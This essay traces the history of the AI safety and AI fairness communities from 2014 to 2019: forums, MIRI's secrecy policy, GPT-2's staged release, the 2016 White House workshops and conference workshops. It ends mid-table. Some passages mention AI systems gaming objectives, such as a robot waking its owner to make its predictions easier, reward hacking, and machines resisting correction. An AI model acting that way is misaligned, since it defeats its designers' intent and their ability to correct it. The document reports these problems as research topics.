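Safety researchers got a shared place for technical discussion in October 2018, when the team behind LessWrong launched the AI Alignment Forum. It replaced MIRI's forum, according to Habryka (2018) in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. The founders explained at launch that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but they expected an online forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review.

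The forum had between 50 and 100 members, mostly from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Russell's Berkeley centre and their collaborators. Only members could post or comment there directly. Everything they wrote there also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could reply, and members could promote good LessWrong posts to the forum. Newcomers became candidates for membership if members often promoted and voted for their work. An outsider could therefore get work onto the forum without a degree or a conference fee, but only by impressing members.

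Before the launch, the organisers asked 34 invited users what they wanted to read. New theory scored 4.4 out of 5, and new machine learning work on alignment scored 4.2. Forecasts of when AGI might arrive scored 2.2. None of the eight kinds of content in the survey dealt with law or discrimination.

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, had defended this way of working in a 2017 post, *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*. He argued that on a forum, every specialist can see all the unfiltered work in a field, and only one of them needs to notice a promising idea and alert the others. He also argued that careless critics damage their own reputations when comments are public, while an anonymous reviewer can reject a good paper for a bad reason and suffer no consequences.

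Some readers disagreed. One had published an article after two anonymous reviewers found important flaws in it, and pointed out that the journal had required each reviewer to write several pages. If the author had just posted the article online, they might have ignored it. Another reader said that sorting good ideas from cranks' ideas took so much effort that academics had given up trying. Dai suggested that busy people look only at posts with many votes or praise from someone they trust. This saves time, but it won't catch a mistake that the trusted people share.

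Speed is still the strongest argument for publishing on forums. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and AI can change a great deal in that time. The same article reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers from the safety community ignore academic venues and then "rediscover" existing methods. Some safety researchers now want more formal checks. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a journal that will pay reviewers and publish their summary of each accepted paper. They plan to start with theoretical work, which often doesn't suit machine learning conferences.

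### MIRI stops publishing by default

In November 2018, less than a month after the forum opened, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless its staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares worried that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Some discoveries don't carry this risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which makes errors easier to control but doesn't make computers faster. But researchers relied on probability theory to develop programs that can recognise a cat, even though the theory can't do this by itself. Soares didn't know which of the two MIRI's results would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

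This worry also made researchers hold back from ideas that might prove dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Soares added that explaining half-formed ideas took time away from improving them. He compared MIRI's work to the laboratory notes of the physicist Michael Faraday, which became far more useful once James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

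Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit staff, get advice from outsiders and show donors what they were paying for. MIRI could accept these drawbacks in 2018 because it had more money than before, and because other groups had taken over much of the work of persuading people since the Puerto Rico conference. It still expected to publish a paper by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues on whether a trained system's own goals would match the ones its developers trained it to pursue.

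The evidence that secrecy helped MIRI's research came from its researchers' own impressions, which nobody else could test because of the policy. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the new research had largely failed, but other researchers could learn little from the failure because the details were private.

### The staged release of GPT-2

Twenty-six researchers from OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's risk centre, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and other organisations published "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" in February 2018. The paper described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI for hacking, drone attacks and propaganda. It recommended that researchers consider misuse before publishing, and study whether they should sometimes share risky work only with trusted groups, as computer security specialists do. Miles Brundage,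 one of the two lead authors, then joined OpenAI and worked on the release of GPT-2.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it explained that people might use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. In May it adopted a plan to release larger versions, meaning those with more parameters (the values that training adjusts), in stages.

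| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | Also released |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

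Many researchers objected. In VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine learning research, said that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and would hardly slow down malicious groups. EFF, which had contributed to the 2018 report on malicious use, complained that OpenAI had only listed general risks, without rigorously assessing them, and had left independent researchers unable to study them. A language researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* was annoyed that journalists had seen results from the large model before any researchers he knew.

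Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made a more general argument in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang argued that governments have to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone, whereas knowing about Photoshop makes people less likely to believe a fake photograph. Zhang thought text generators were like Photoshop, so the best defence was to make everyone familiar with them, and would have accepted at most a short delay with a fixed end date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that the comparison was too comforting, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

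OpenAI's researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage told VentureBeat that they weren't confident people would use the model more for good than for harm. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Jack Clark said that if people eventually built AGI, they would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called the staged release useful for this reason. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it set a precedent but did little good in this case, because other people could easily copy the work.

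OpenAI reported in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that by August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of these groups also chose not to release their largest models, so OpenAI had influenced other developers even though it couldn't stop them from replicating the model.

The delay also gave researchers time to study the risks. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, though a person had selected some of the samples. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports a detection rate of about 95%, but a detector with that accuracy would produce many false alarms if synthetic articles were rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 articles are synthetic and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 synthetic articles and 495 genuine ones, so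 about five in six flagged articles would be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, the level OpenAI thought a practical system might need, it would wrongly flag only about 10.

OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse" by November. That could mean the delay worked or the danger was small. OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

### Disclosure and outside audits

Fairness researchers had spent these years asking companies to reveal more. Their position didn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's, since someone could object to keeping COMPAS's formula secret because it hurts defendants and still worry that a public text generator might help propagandists. But OpenAI had given biased language as one reason for withholding GPT-2, and outsiders couldn't measure that bias without access to the model.

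OpenAI dealt with this by choosing four research partners, including a team at the University of Oregon that designed tests for bias. Under the FAT/ML principles, any interested third party should be able to run such tests, not just those a company selects. OpenAI also borrowed from the fairness community by publishing a model card for GPT-2, using the format that Margaret Mitchell's team had developed at Google. It based the card partly on its own checks for gender, racial and religious bias, which it said were incomplete, and asked for help in developing better ones. Ryan Calo, who had attended both communities' conferences, was among those who commented on a draft of the February announcement.

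### An outside view of the safety community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) is the main outside study of how the safety community produces knowledge. It describes an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models, then spends evenings reading safety papers on those forums. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other in this way, and that outsiders need to understand how the community's moral convictions shape its claims.

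If people join a community through the same forums where they learn what matters and have their work judged, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But this doesn't show that they are wrong. Nor does it show that safety researchers were unusually closed, because Ahmed and colleagues didn't study other communities in depth. Their study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose editors also criticized academic computer science. According to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors argued that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seemed to limit what computer scientists could publish.

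### What a count of papers leaves out

These habits make it hard to compare the two literatures by counting papers. AI safety still had no peer-reviewed conference of its own in 2025, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to assemble its papers by hand. They collected 1,780, compared with 1,770 on fairness and ethics from FAccT and AIES. The nearly equal totals reflect how they searched, not the size of the fields.

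Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts because these usually lack the standard records that such a study needs. This excludes much of the safety community's discussion from before 2020, and no search could find MIRI's private work. A collection from two conferences also excludes fairness work such as Barocas and Selbst's law review article, ProPublica's investigation and AI Now's reports. The AIES proceedings are not purely a fairness literature, because the conference also accepted work on alignment, including a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. To learn how often the two communities discussed each other's ideas before 2020, someone would have to read the forums and policy reports as well as the papers.

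## The White House workshops on AI in 2016

The two communities published in different places, but in 2016 the White House asked both for advice. Ed Felten, who had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop, was by then a deputy chief technology officer in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). That summer his office held public workshops around the country and invited written comments from the public. In October a government subcommittee that he co-chaired completed a report on AI that covered both fairness and safety. The workshops mostly covered the two subjects separately, and only a few speakers had ties to both communities.

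### Four workshops or five?

| Date | Place | Subject | OSTP's partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | University of Washington, National Economic Council |
| 7 June | Washington | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
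| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic effects | New York University, National Economic Council |

This list comes from the October report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Other accounts list four workshops because they leave out Palo Alto, which was part of a larger summit for entrepreneurs. Spice (2016), writing in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* on 22 June, the day before the Palo Alto session, called Pittsburgh the third of four. The AI Now Institute still counts four. But Felten and Lyons (2016) referred to five events when they released the public comments that September. Terah Lyons was a policy adviser who worked with Felten on the whole project.

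More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington one online.

### Safety engineering in Pittsburgh

The Pittsburgh organisers thought doubts about safety had become the main limit on using AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. The car's safety is harder to guarantee if its software keeps learning, and harder still if it has to deal with other machines that are also learning. The organisers wanted AI researchers to work with specialists in assurance, who gather evidence that a system will behave as intended. William Scherlis, who ran the workshop, told Spice that engineers had a "window of opportunity" to make safety part of normal practice while the technology was still new.

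Seventeen experts spoke on four panels at the public workshop. Nine came from universities, four from companies and four from the federal government. Most were computer scientists or engineers, and none represented MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), OpenAI or the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

The safety community was better represented at a technical meeting on AI safety that Carnegie Mellon held the day before. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists nine speakers, including Richard Mallah of FLI and Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, who had posted "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" the previous week. But most of the speakers still came from outside the community that had formed around advanced AI.

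### Social effects in New York

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker chaired the New York symposium, called AI Now. About 100 experts spent the day in a private workshop on inequality, labour, healthcare and ethics, and the public could attend talks and panels that evening. Crawford called these subjects "the structural issues of the present", according to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016). She wanted to discuss who would benefit from AI, who would decide how it worked and who would face the risks.

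The technology news site GeekWire reported some of the answers. Latanya Sweeney, who had studied racial bias in online ads, said that elected representatives should control the norms built into software. After her study, she had asked Google to change its advertising system, but "they chose not to do so." Lucy Suchman, who studied how people work with machines, doubted that a robot could care for the elderly and suggested paying human carers more. Jason Furman, President Obama's chief economist, wanted faster innovation and worried most that there wasn't enough AI.

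| | Pittsburgh | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How can engineers show that an AI system is safe? | Who gains from AI, who controls it and who bears the risk? |
| Speakers | Mostly computer scientists and engineers, with some defence and intelligence officials | Social scientists, computer scientists, economists, and company and city leaders |
| Typical case | A self-driving car in roadworks | Ads that suggest a person with a Black-sounding name has an arrest record |
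| Suggested remedies | Testing, mathematical verification and methods from older kinds of engineering | Democratic control, outside inspection and changes in how society values work |

A speaker at each event wanted much more testing. In Pittsburgh, Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, argued that nobody understood AI programs well enough to predict their mistakes, so developers should list everything that might go wrong and design a test for each item. In New York, Sweeney pointed out that ordinary products undergo safety tests and independent reviews, and suggested something similar for some AI. Unlike Moore's method, hers would also help when a company didn't want to find its own mistakes.

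### People with ties to both communities

Felten, the former FAT/ML speaker, was the most obvious link, since he spoke on both days in Pittsburgh and again in New York.

Anupam Datta, who spoke on a Pittsburgh panel about mathematical models, had worked on the study of gender and Google's job ads that Michael Tschantz presented in Montreal. Datta and two colleagues had since published a more general way of examining a program without seeing its code. A tester feeds in invented cases, changes one detail at a time and checks whether the results change. If a lender's program approves 70 of 100 invented applicants, but only 50 when the tester changes only their addresses, the address must be affecting its decisions. A safety engineer could use the same method to check whether a car's braking depends on something it should ignore.

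Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, who was on the committee for FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, spoke in New York. But GeekWire reported only his remarks on healthcare, such as how an independent panel reviewed DeepMind's medical work in Britain. Ryan Calo and Crawford, who helped organise the series, also knew some safety researchers. But in *Nature* that October, they complained that there was still no agreed way to measure AI's effects on people over time.

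### The AI Now 2016 report

Crawford and Whittaker published a report on the New York symposium that September. It covered the same four subjects and made recommendations to the people who build, buy, use and regulate AI. They asked developers to work with the communities their systems would affect, and wanted fair labour rules to account for software that manages workers. They also asked the government to clarify that laws against computer fraud and copyright infringement did not forbid research into biased software. Researchers who tested websites with fake accounts, as Datta and Tschantz had done with simulated users, risked breaking the sites' terms of use.

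Crawford and Whittaker limited the symposium to the next five to ten years and put "near-term" in its title. The limit kept the discussion on decisions that hospitals, employers and governments were about to make. It also excluded AGI, if AGI was as far away as the White House believed.

The time limit didn't rule out all safety research. Amodei and colleagues had written about faults in existing learning methods, and a hospital might buy a system with those faults well within ten years. The organisers could have included these faults under healthcare, but they had chosen subjects by the parts of society AI would affect rather than the ways a machine might fail.

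### What the public asked for

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited anyone to comment and received 161 responses by its deadline of 22 July. *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reproduces them in full. One person's answers appear as three separate responses, so there were fewer respondents than responses. A truck driver warned that automation would cause mass unemployment, and another respondent wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!", probably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

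The organisations and companies had more detailed requests:

| Respondent | Main request |
|---|---|
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Research combining machine learning, program verification and the mathematics of agents, and incentives for developers to cooperate |
| Andrew Critch, MIRI | Training AI researchers to search for ways their systems could fail |
| Nick Bostrom, FHI | Research on oversight, safe interruption, reward hacking and learning what people want |
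| Ian Goodfellow, OpenAI | Public money for research on systems that learn their users' values |
| Anthony Aguirre, FLI | More funding for research on safety, ethics and policy |
| Stephen Smith, AAAI | A new discipline of AI safety engineering, and possible limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions |
| Andrew Kim, Google | Engineering research on both accidents and discrimination |
| Chris Nicholson, Skymind, an AI company | Transparency for algorithms that courts and police use |

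Critch's request conflicts with Moore's confidence in testing. Critch wrote that machine learning researchers often build something first and see what it does, which works well for present systems. But he thought nobody should try this with a superintelligent machine, and that researchers needed a theory of its behavior before switching it on, even for a test.

MIRI and its allies did not ask the government to restrict AI development. Soares advised against broad regulation because specialists were so uncertain about the future and AI might save many lives. He hoped that cooperation between companies and countries would discourage a race. The AAAI doubted the prospect of superintelligence but was more willing to impose limits in one respect. Smith gave the example of high-speed financial trading, where programs already made decisions faster than anyone could supervise.

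These safety responses are easy to find because MIRI published a selection of them. MIRI chose responses about safety and the distant future, so the selection can't show how common such concerns were among all 161 responses. It includes Google's response, which praises both "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the work of Moritz Hardt, a FAT/ML co-founder then at Google.

There is less evidence of what fairness and civil rights groups requested. The National Science and Technology Council reported that many comments called for a more diverse AI workforce, partly to reduce the risk of biased algorithms, but it didn't name the commenters. In its discussion of fully autonomous weapons, it cited a response from Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning to ban them. Nicholson's request for transparency in courts and policing came closest to the fairness community's demands, but he also predicted,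 without objecting, that better algorithms would make "pre-crime units" possible.

### How the October report combined fairness and safety

The White House released the main report on 12 October 2016. The report covered fairness and safety in one chapter, and the subcommittee argued that they were related "at a technical level" because in both cases developers had to avoid unintended harm and collect evidence that it was unlikely.

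One of its examples came from Hardt. Suppose a website uses software to detect false names, and the software learns that a first name nobody else has is probably invented. A name shared by one person in 1,000 will appear about 100 times in a majority group of 100,000 users, but only about once in a minority group of 1,000. The software will flag the minority user's name as false, although nobody gave it bad data or programmed it to treat that group differently. On safety, the subcommittee reproduced Amodei and colleagues' list of what might go wrong with a cleaning robot.

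This comparison works well for mistakes that developers would want to fix, but it leaves out a central concern of each community. Crawford asked who should decide how AI works, and that question remains when a system does exactly what its owner intended, because it can still benefit the owner at everyone else's expense. The safety community worried about machines that resist correction, in which case a developer may know about the fault and be unable to fix it.

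The recommendations were more specific about fairness than about safety. The subcommittee said federal agencies that used AI for important decisions about individuals should take extra care to ensure, with evidence, that it was effective and fair. It also said agencies that funded such systems for state and local governments should review their grant terms so that the products would be fair and sufficiently transparent. A state using federal money to buy risk scores for its courts might have had to meet these conditions. On safety, the subcommittee asked AI specialists and safety engineers to build a mature field together. It also wanted universities to teach AI students about ethics, security, privacy and safety.

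None of this was binding. The subcommittee reported that commenters generally thought broad regulation of AI research or practice would be unwise. It preferred to adapt existing rules, such as those for cars and aircraft.

### The forecast about AGI

The National Science and Technology Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, two senior officials wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's general intelligence within 20 years. This prediction was more confident than the evidence allowed, since half of the researchers in the survey the Council cited thought human-level AI had at least an even chance of arriving by 2040.

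Ten years later, the forecast looks much too cautious. Researchers had suggested that one sign of progress would be a model that could learn to translate English into Spanish and use that knowledge to write poetry in Russian. Language models now do this easily, along with programming and advanced mathematics.

The subcommittee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government's near-term policies should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. The government should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, fund research on more capable systems and how to manage them, and watch for signs that AGI was approaching. Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired*. He thought it sensible to look for such signs, but expected people to see AGI coming over several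 decades and have time to respond.

MIRI called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI reasonable. MIRI had asked for research and advised against broad regulation, and the subcommittee agreed on both. Agreement would have been harder if safety researchers had asked the government to slow AI development, which would have large, immediate downsides and make little sense if the danger were negligible. Monitoring helps only if officials can recognise the signs early enough to act, and safety researchers thought some of the necessary research could take decades.

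### After the change of president

*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, the last White House report in the series, was dated 20 December 2016 and acknowledged that "more work remains". Donald Trump took office a month later. Felten and Lyons left the government, and OSTP had no permanent director until January 2019. At the second AI Now symposium in July 2017, Crawford and Whittaker called the process stalled and complained that the new Treasury secretary had dismissed AI's effect on jobs as not even on his radar, according to the AI Now Institute.

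Part of the work survived in a plan for federal AI research published alongside the October report. The plan had separate strategies for AI's ethical and social effects and for its safety. The government asked for comments on the plan in September 2018 and updated it in June 2019. NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020) notes that the new version kept most of the old one and added a strategy on partnerships with companies.

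The personal contacts also lasted. Crawford, Whittaker and Calo all went to Asilomar in January 2017. Lyons became the first executive director of the Partnership on AI, where Felten co-chaired the fairness group.

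## Fairness and safety at the main machine learning conferences

The large AI conferences gave fairness and safety researchers more regular chances to meet than the White House did. Both communities held workshops at these conferences between 2014 and 2019, sometimes in the same building and the same week. Some researchers from the two communities then exchanged ideas, mostly those who worked on the mathematics, but joint papers were rare. Even at a conference founded to cover both subjects, nearly every paper dealt with only one or neither.

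### Workshops from 2014 to 2019

A workshop is a small meeting on one topic, usually a day long, within a larger conference. NIPS (NeurIPS from late 2018), ICML and ICLR are machine learning conferences, while AAAI and IJCAI cover AI in general. These were the main workshops on fairness or safety:

| Date | Conference | Workshop | Organisers | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | NIPS | FAT/ML, which later also met at ICML | Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt | Discrimination, interpretable classifiers |
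| June 2016 | ICML | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | Jacob Steinhardt and others | Unfamiliar or hostile data |
| December 2016 | NIPS | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Adrian Weller, David Duvenaud, Percy Liang | Unfamiliar data, learning people's values, monitoring |
| February 2017 | AAAI | AI, Ethics, and Society | Toby Walsh (editor) | Ethics and social effects |
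| August 2017 | ICML | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | | Robustness, adapting to change |
| December 2017 | NIPS | Aligned Artificial Intelligence | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, David Krueger, Anca Dragan | Learning complex objectives, reliability, human error |
| January 2019 | AAAI | SafeAI | Huáscar Espinoza, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three others | Safety engineering, automated driving, AGI |
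| May 2019 | ICLR | Safe ML | Silvia Chiappa, Viktoriya Krakovna, Weller and five others | Objectives, robustness, monitoring |
| August 2019 | IJCAI | AISafety | Espinoza, Han Yu and six others | Safe learning, vehicles, alignment and bias |

Safety researchers used these workshops to win acceptance in mainstream machine learning. CSER, the Cambridge risk centre, co-sponsored the December 2016 meeting, which attracted 29 papers. CSER wanted such workshops to "embed safety in the wider field" and give safety researchers somewhere to publish. In NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the organisers described their subject as reliability and gave self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples. But in their call for papers (*CfP*), they also asked how to make sure that a system reflects its users' values, and they thanked Open Philanthropy for support.

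The same conference had a symposium on machine learning and the law and a workshop on interpretability. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) classed both as work on "near-term AI safety issues". By that definition, much fairness research was already safety research, though few fairness researchers called it that.

Krakovna and her co-organisers tried to bring near-term and long-term safety research together at the Safe ML workshop at ICLR in 2019. They grouped fairness with reward hacking under "specification", which means defining what a system is for. About 100 people came. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counted 35 accepted papers, including five about long-term safety, two about fairness and 14 about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. One panel wanted social scientists to contribute more to mathematical definitions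 of fairness. Another warned that a solution to a near-term problem might not be general enough to help with alignment, even if the two problems looked alike.

The AI safety workshop at IJCAI that August put alignment, ethics and bias into a single session (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, 2019).

### "The Trouble with Bias"

Kate Crawford gave a keynote at NIPS in December 2017, when nearly 8,000 researchers attended the conference. A keynote reaches many more people than a workshop, which usually draws only those already interested in its subject. Crawford distinguished two kinds of harm, an idea she had developed with Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach.

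A harm of allocation occurs when a system unfairly withholds an opportunity or resource, as when a bank's software keeps refusing mortgages to women. A harm of representation occurs when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", in Crawford's words, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*. This can happen even if no one loses a loan or a job. For example, Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", but Google's translation software translated two Turkish sentences with that pronoun as "She is a nurse" and "He is a doctor".

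Computer scientists had mostly studied allocation, which is easier to measure. A researcher can compare the rates at which a bank approves men and women, but a translation program has no approval rates to compare. The two harms can be connected. Crawford cited Latanya Sweeney's study of ads that suggested people with Black-sounding names had arrest records. An employer who saw such an ad might reject an applicant, but Crawford thought the stereotype did harm even if no employer saw the ad.

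Developers often responded to such problems by removing offensive associations from the data, which Crawford called "scrubbing to neutral". She asked who would decide what was neutral. If most chief executives are men, for example, an image search for "CEO" could show the actual proportion of women or a more equal one. Choosing either one means judging whether the present world is an acceptable standard.

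According to Abel's *NIPS 2017 Notes* (2017), Crawford wanted researchers to examine systems for unfairness, take other disciplines seriously and think harder about the ethics of classifying people. She also asked whether there were systems nobody should build, and gave the example of software for screening people at the US border.

Some researchers responded by extending the mathematics. In *Fairness in representation* (2019), Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues gave two formal definitions of stereotyping, showed how it could lead to unfair allocation, and tested remedies on artificial data. Their work made part of Crawford's idea measurable, but artificial data can't show how a stereotype affects the people it describes. Crawford's distinction between representational and allocative harms was still in use in 2023, when *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* applied it to software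 that labels images, which is seldom used to allocate anything.

Four days after Crawford's talk, safety researchers held the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop at the same conference. In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues asked how to design systems that follow "the values and goals of society at large". The organisers concentrated on how a machine could learn people's preferences, and their description doesn't mention discrimination or what to do when social groups want different things. Crawford had asked who would benefit from machine learning and who might be harmed. Neither Abel's notes on her keynote nor its official abstract mentions loss of control.

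The shared venue helped people who were curious about both subjects. Abel, who mainly studied how machines learn by trial and error, called Crawford's talk a highlight and looked forward to reading Hadfield-Menell's paper on badly designed objectives.

### Harassment, diversity and the NIPS name

Fairness researchers also wanted to change who attended these conferences and how attendees were treated. At NIPS 2017, 90% of the authors were men. Timnit Gebru, who co-founded the Black in AI workshop, first held there that year, argued that researchers choose which problems to solve. In Microsoft's *Debugging data*, she warned that a homogeneous group might neglect problems that affect many other people.

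Wallach co-founded Women in Machine Learning after sharing a hotel room with three other women at NIPS in 2005, and more than 650 women were expected at its 2017 workshop. As a programme co-chair of NIPS 2017, she also helped add fairness, accountability and transparency to the topics in the conference's call for papers.

That December, Kristian Lum, a statistician who studied policing software and later helped run FAT*, published an account of sexual harassment at academic conferences. People also complained about the name "NIPS", which is both an ethnic slur and slang for nipples. An unofficial event before the 2017 conference was called "TITS", and Gizmodo reported that Elon Musk joked about it to attendees. In March 2018, staff and students at Johns Hopkins University asked the NIPS board to change the conference's name.

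The board polled past attendees and received 2,270 responses. Packt reports that about 44% of the women supported a new name, compared with 28% of the men. Men outnumbered women among respondents by more than six to one, so overall support was about 30%. In October the board kept the name, saying the poll had shown no clear consensus, according to Synced (2018).

Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia then started a petition, *#ProtestNIPS* (2018), which argued that a majority's opinion shouldn't decide a question that mainly affected a minority. More than 1,200 people signed within a week. Critics told The Register (2018) that the poll had also missed anyone who avoided the conference because of its name. Terrence Sejnowski, the president of the conference's foundation, replied that the organisers had made every effort to keep the poll fair. In November the board gave way and adopted "NeurIPS".

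The dispute didn't divide fairness researchers from safety researchers. Ian Goodfellow, who had spoken at the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop, signed the petition. Jeff Dean of Google, Anandkumar and two others co-wrote a paper supporting the change.

### Shared technical subjects

**Interpretability** is the study of helping people understand why a model produces its results. The organisers of the first FAT/ML workshop asked for classifiers that were easy to interpret, and the panellists at Safe ML in 2019 thought interpretability would help with every safety problem. The two communities often wanted explanations for different people, such as defendants and engineers, but Cynthia Rudin's talk at Safe ML was relevant to both communities. She argued that developers needn't give up accuracy to make a model interpretable.

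A few well-known papers on interpretability cite work from both communities. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's "Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (2017) cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on safety and Hardt's work on discrimination. It also cites an essay by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that opens with a bank whose mortgage software seems to discriminate by race. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the case to argue that people should be able to inspect such software. Kim later chaired a FAT* track. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" itself cites research on fairness and transparency.

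These citations, which mostly appear in lists of reasons why a subject matters, show that the researchers knew of the other community's work. None of the papers builds on a method from the other side, but a handful of famous papers can't show what was typical. The overlap was clearer by 2025, when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that transparency was a major concern in both literatures.

**Changing data** was a second shared problem. Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2017), in *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, a talk at a Future of Life Institute workshop, pointed out that classical theory assumes a system will meet the same mix of cases in use as in training. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for speakers with a common accent and 20% wrong for speakers with a rare one. If 90% of the test recordings have the common accent, the average error is

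$$0.9\times 5\%+0.1\times 20\%=6.5\%$$

If a hospital then uses the recogniser where half the patients have the rare accent, the average becomes

$$0.5\times 5\%+0.5\times 20\%=12.5\%$$

The average error rate has nearly doubled even though the software hasn't changed, but the rate was always four times as high for one group. Measuring errors separately for each accent before release would have revealed both problems.

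Both communities also studied **objectives that measure the wrong thing**. At Safe ML, Krueger and colleagues described a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. It could make the answer easier to predict by waking the owner early every morning. Crime prediction software can have a similar effect without any planning. If it sends more police to a neighbourhood, they will probably make more arrests there, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction.

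Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a remedy in "Inverse Reward Design", presented at NIPS in 2017. Their machine treats the written objective as evidence of what its designers wanted in the situations they had considered, and remains uncertain about what they wanted in other situations. A delivery robot whose designers had thought only about grass and gravel would therefore be cautious on ice. This helps when designers forget something, but it won't help a defendant if the people who commissioned the software are satisfied with an unfair result.

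### The conference on AI, Ethics, and Society

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) began in New Orleans in February 2018. Its sponsors included the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and DeepMind Ethics & Society. Huw Price of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre chaired the philosophy programme, and Stuart Russell and Krakovna were on the programme committee. The fairness community had weaker links to the conference. Only two of the committee's 44 members, Deven Desai and Nicholas Mattei, are also on ACM FAccT's committee list for 2019.

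The AIES *Program Guide* (2018) lists an hour on value alignment followed immediately by an hour on bias and fairness in the same room. In each session, four speakers had ten minutes each and then formed a panel. Anyone who stayed heard both subjects, but the alignment and fairness researchers sat on separate panels. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this kind of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence".

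The bibliographic database dblp lists 57 papers in *AIES 2018* and 69 in *AIES 2019*, excluding invited talks and student abstracts. The table groups them by topic, based on their titles. "Fairness" covers bias, fair treatment and audits of software that judges people. "Safety" covers accidents, correcting machines, aligning them with human values, and races between developers.

| Subject | 2018 | 2019 | Total |
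|---|---|---|---|
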